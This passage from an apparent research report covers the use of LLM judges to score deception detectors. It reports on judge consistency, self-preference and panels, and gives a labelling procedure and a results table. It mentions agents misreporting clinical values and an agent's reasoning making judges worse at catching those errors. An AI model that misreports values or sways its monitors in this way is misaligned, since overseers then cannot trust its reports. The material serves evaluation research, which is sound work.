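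The agent's reasoning made the judges 0.18 worse at spotting misreported clinical values. Some judges also noticed an error but still gave a verdict of "safe". Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts, and in nine of them the explanation mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record.

A judge can also give consistent verdicts but miss changes that should alter them. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited claims. Some edits changed only the formatting, word order or style. Others made the claim overstate the evidence, for instance by deleting "may" or by extending a result from one river basin to all river basins. Three human annotators checked which edits changed the correct verdict.

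Seven judges, run at settings that kept them steady, changed their verdicts after an average of 5.5% of the harmless edits and only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Removing a hedge changed 21.0% of verdicts, while strengthening a word, such as "some" to "all", changed 44.5%. A seller who changes "the gearbox should be fine" to "the gearbox is fine" makes a similar edit. A judge that gives both versions the same label will look very consistent, so consistency tests need matched pairs in which the label should change.

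### Using several judges

Judges from different developers can disagree even when each is consistent with itself, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found for judgements of safety. The paper also warns that the simple agreement rate overstates how well judges agree when one verdict dominates. Two judges that each independently labelled a random 95% of replies as flags would agree 90.5% of the time.

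Judges may favour models from their own developer, but the evidence is mixed. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 came second for safety on open-ended questions under its own developer's judge but near the bottom under the other judges. The effect for GPT-5.5 alone was not statistically significant after allowing for how severe each judge was in general. Ghafouri found that an apparent preference for agents from the judge's own family disappeared once she accounted for the type of error. Even so, avoiding a judge from the detector's developer takes little effort.

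Combining judges does not remove the need for hand labels. In the medical study, a panel that counted ties in the model's favour agreed with a strict clinician no better than the worst single judge. Requiring all the judges to approve an answer roughly halved the number of overly lenient verdicts. Ghafouri's six judges made many of the same mistakes, so combining them raised J only from 0.81, for the best single judge, to about 0.85.

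Statistics that need no correct labels can't detect the judge's errors either. In Zhu's study, a standard measure of internal consistency was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free labels. The measure mainly reflected the set of answers and gave no indication of the judge's tendency to accept missing points.

### A procedure for readable verdicts

These findings suggest the following steps:

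1. Require a first line that says "Verdict: flag" or "Verdict: clear", and read it with a program that tolerates bold type. Record a missing line as missing. If the agent won't write such a line in real use, test it without one too, because asking for a verdict may itself make the agent more suspicious.
2. If a judge has to read free text, hide the true label, the detector's name and any file name that reveals either. Give the judge a written rule on whether a request for more documents counts as a flag, and use the same instructions on both sides.
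3. Have two people label a random sample of replies from each side and each detector, without seeing the true labels. Report q₁ and q₀ for each sample, with intervals. Use PPI++ if the sample comes from the same run as the test, and Rogan–Gladen only if the judge's error rates really do carry over.
4. Run judges from several developers on the same replies.
5. Report the TPR, FPR and ranking of detectors under each judge.

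For the careful and suspicious detectors above, the last step would give this table:

| Verdicts read from | Careful: TPR, FPR, J | Suspicious: TPR, FPR, J | Higher J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict line | 0.80, 0.15, 0.65 | 0.95, 0.40, 0.55 | Careful |
| Judge with equal errors on both sides | 0.79, 0.27, 0.52 | 0.91, 0.47, 0.44 | Careful |
| Judge that saw the true labels | 0.80, 0.075, 0.725 | 0.95, 0.20, 0.75 | Suspicious |

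Averaging the three rows would still put the careful detector first, but it would hide that one judge missed half of the false flags. The hand-labelled replies from honest sellers would reveal this.
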